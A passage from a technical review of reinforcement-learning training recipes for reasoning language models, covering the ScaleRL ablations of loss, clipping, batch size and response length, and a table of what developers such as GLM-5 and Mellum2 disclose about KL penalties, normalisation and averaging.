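They then combined the best choices and changed one at a time back to its original setting, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. This time no change moved the ceiling by more than 0.02, their margin of error, and the runs differed mainly in speed. Replacing CISPO with DAPO's loss, for example, lowered $B$ from 2.01 to 1.77 in fits that assumed the same ceiling for all runs.

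The same choice of loss or precision thus changed the ceiling in one context but not the other. Khatri and colleagues explain that some parts of the recipe protect against the same problem. Higher precision reduces the small differences between the generating and training programs, and these differences do the most harm under GRPO's and DAPO's losses. Either higher precision or a different loss may therefore be nearly enough on its own. In Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, higher precision still improved results with the full recipe.

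The early ceilings are also less certain than the later ones. The starting recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, so its ceiling is extrapolated from a short run. The margin of 0.02 comes from three runs of the finished, stable recipe and may be too small for the early recipes.

One clipping setting, the upper limit in DAPO's loss, did affect the ceiling, which first rose and then fell as the limit increased. With CISPO, caps of 4, 5 and 8 gave about the same result. GSPO worked poorly with limits near 0.0004, the scale its inventors recommend, and well near 0.004. YSS and colleagues had found 0.2 best for GSPO with smaller models, so a published clipping limit may not suit a different setup. Several GSPO runs also diverged partway through training, and on Scout, restarting from an earlier copy of the weights did not help.

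Larger batches and longer responses raised the ceiling even with the finished recipe. The ceiling rose from 0.610 to 0.645 when Khatri and colleagues increased the batch from 768 to 2,048 responses. It rose by the same amount when they raised the generation limit from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens. Both changes slowed early progress. Scout reached a ceiling of 0.710.

These results agree with *Tricks or Traps?* only in part. Normalisation made little difference in Khatri and colleagues' experiments, as in those of Liu, Liu and colleagues on hard data. Khatri and colleagues' model had already learned to reason from examples, and the advice in *Tricks or Traps?* implies that the sequence-mean might suit such a model best. But the token-mean within each group had the highest ceiling in early experiments, and the choice of mean hardly mattered in the finished recipe.

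Khatri and colleagues also compared ScaleRL with their own versions of other recipes, and ScaleRL had the highest ceiling. Their version of DAPO discarded groups whose rewards were all equal but used a larger batch to compensate instead of replacing them. Replacing those groups brought the largest gain in *DAPO*'s table, so the comparison may understate the original recipe's performance.

The study's curves measure the average accuracy of single answers, not pass@k, so they give little evidence of how the parts affect variety. Entropy fell in every setting where Khatri and colleagues tracked it. It fell almost identically per step with batches of 768 and 2,048 responses, but the larger batch gave a much better model, so low entropy alone was a poor predictor of performance.

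Response length is also hard to interpret in these runs because the program interrupted the model's reasoning at a random point between 10,000 and 12,000 tokens and told it to give a final answer. Replacing this rule with a length penalty in the reward did not improve results. Runs usually became unstable when 10% to 15% of responses still exceeded the limit, so controlling length was important for stable training.

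### What developers disclose

None of these three studies tests a KL penalty or compares a critic with a group baseline, so the evidence from whole recipes mostly concerns normalisation, clipping and averaging. Model reports show more of what developers choose, but they usually don't include ablations.

Three reports from 2026 describe their settings in some detail. *GLM-5* (2026) covers a large open model for reasoning and programming, *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) a mixture-of-experts model, and *Aryabhata 2* (2026) a science and mathematics model trained on two H100 processors. The table compares these models with two from 2025, Magistral and MiniMax-M1. For those two, it uses the recipes as Khatri and colleagues describe and reproduce them. Dashes mark terms outside this comparison.

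| Model | KL penalty | Baseline | Divisor | Clipping | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magistral | None | Group average | Batch standard deviation | Wider upper limit | Token-mean within group |
| MiniMax-M1 | None | Group average | — | CISPO | Token-mean within group |
| GLM-5, reasoning stage | None | Group average | Group standard deviation | 0.2 below, 0.28 above | Sequence-mean |
| Mellum2 | None | Group average | — | PPO clipping | Token-mean |
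| Aryabhata 2 | None | Group average | None | Wider upper limit | — |

All five recipes omit the KL penalty, but for different reasons. GLM-5 dropped it for faster improvement, and Aryabhata 2 dropped it because there was no room in memory for a reference model. *Mellum2 Technical Report* points to other large open systems that had dropped the term. These last two reasons are practical and don't show how the penalty would have affected length or variety. DeepSeek-V3.2 went against the trend and kept a penalty.

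GLM-5 retains both features that Dr. GRPO removes. *GLM-5* reports that this stage trained entirely on fresh responses, so its clipping limits may have no effect.

GLM-5 and Mellum2 use a second filter, IcePop, for differences between the generating and training programs. IcePop divides a token's probability in the training program by its probability in the generating program, with the same model weights in both. In GLM-5, a token with a ratio between 0.5 and 2 stays in the loss, weighted by the ratio, and IcePop drops any other token. For example, if a token's probability is 0.03 in the training program and 0.01 in the generating program, the ratio is 3, so the token has no effect on the update. Unlike PPO's clipping, IcePop ignores the sign of the advantage.

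Entropy also collapsed from a numerical cause during GLM-5's training. The model uses an attention method that selects the 2,048 most relevant earlier positions for each new token. When the selection code could return slightly different positions for the same input, performance and entropy dropped sharply after a few training steps. Code that always made the same selection prevented this, with the same reward and training objective.

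The end of GLM-5's training makes attribution harder still. After the reinforcement learning stages, the developers used earlier versions of the model as teachers to recover skills that it had partly lost. For this stage they replaced the advantage of each token with

$$\hat{A}_t = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}.$$

Apart from the filters and averaging, the resulting gradient is the gradient of the single-token reverse KL towards the teacher. The developers removed the KL penalty from the reasoning stage, but the final stage trains only on a KL divergence. The length and variety of the final model's answers therefore depend on that stage as well as on the rewards.

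DeepSeek describes a similar sequence in its model card for DeepSeek-V4. It trained separate expert models with supervised examples and GRPO, then distilled them into a single model, which learned from the experts' probabilities on its own responses.

Neither the name GRPO nor the name of the training library determines the terms in the table. Liu and colleagues found in 2025 that the PPO code in TRL, OpenRLHF and verl averaged the loss within each response. In May 2026, *Aryabhata 2* described token-level GRPO implementations as standard. Two runs with the same library name may therefore use different averaging rules, so a report needs to state the version and the settings for the KL penalty, normalisation, clipping and averaging. "Token-level" averaging can also mean either an average over one prompt's group or one over the whole batch.

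Closed developers have disclosed much less. Khatri and colleagues note that OpenAI released no details of how it trained its o1 models, the first well-known reasoning models. In 2025, *DAPO* also listed xAI's Grok 3 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking among the models whose developers had not published the main parts of their training recipes. Outsiders can measure the length of such a model's answers, but they can't tell whether it results from a length penalty, the averaging rule or the reward for correct answers.
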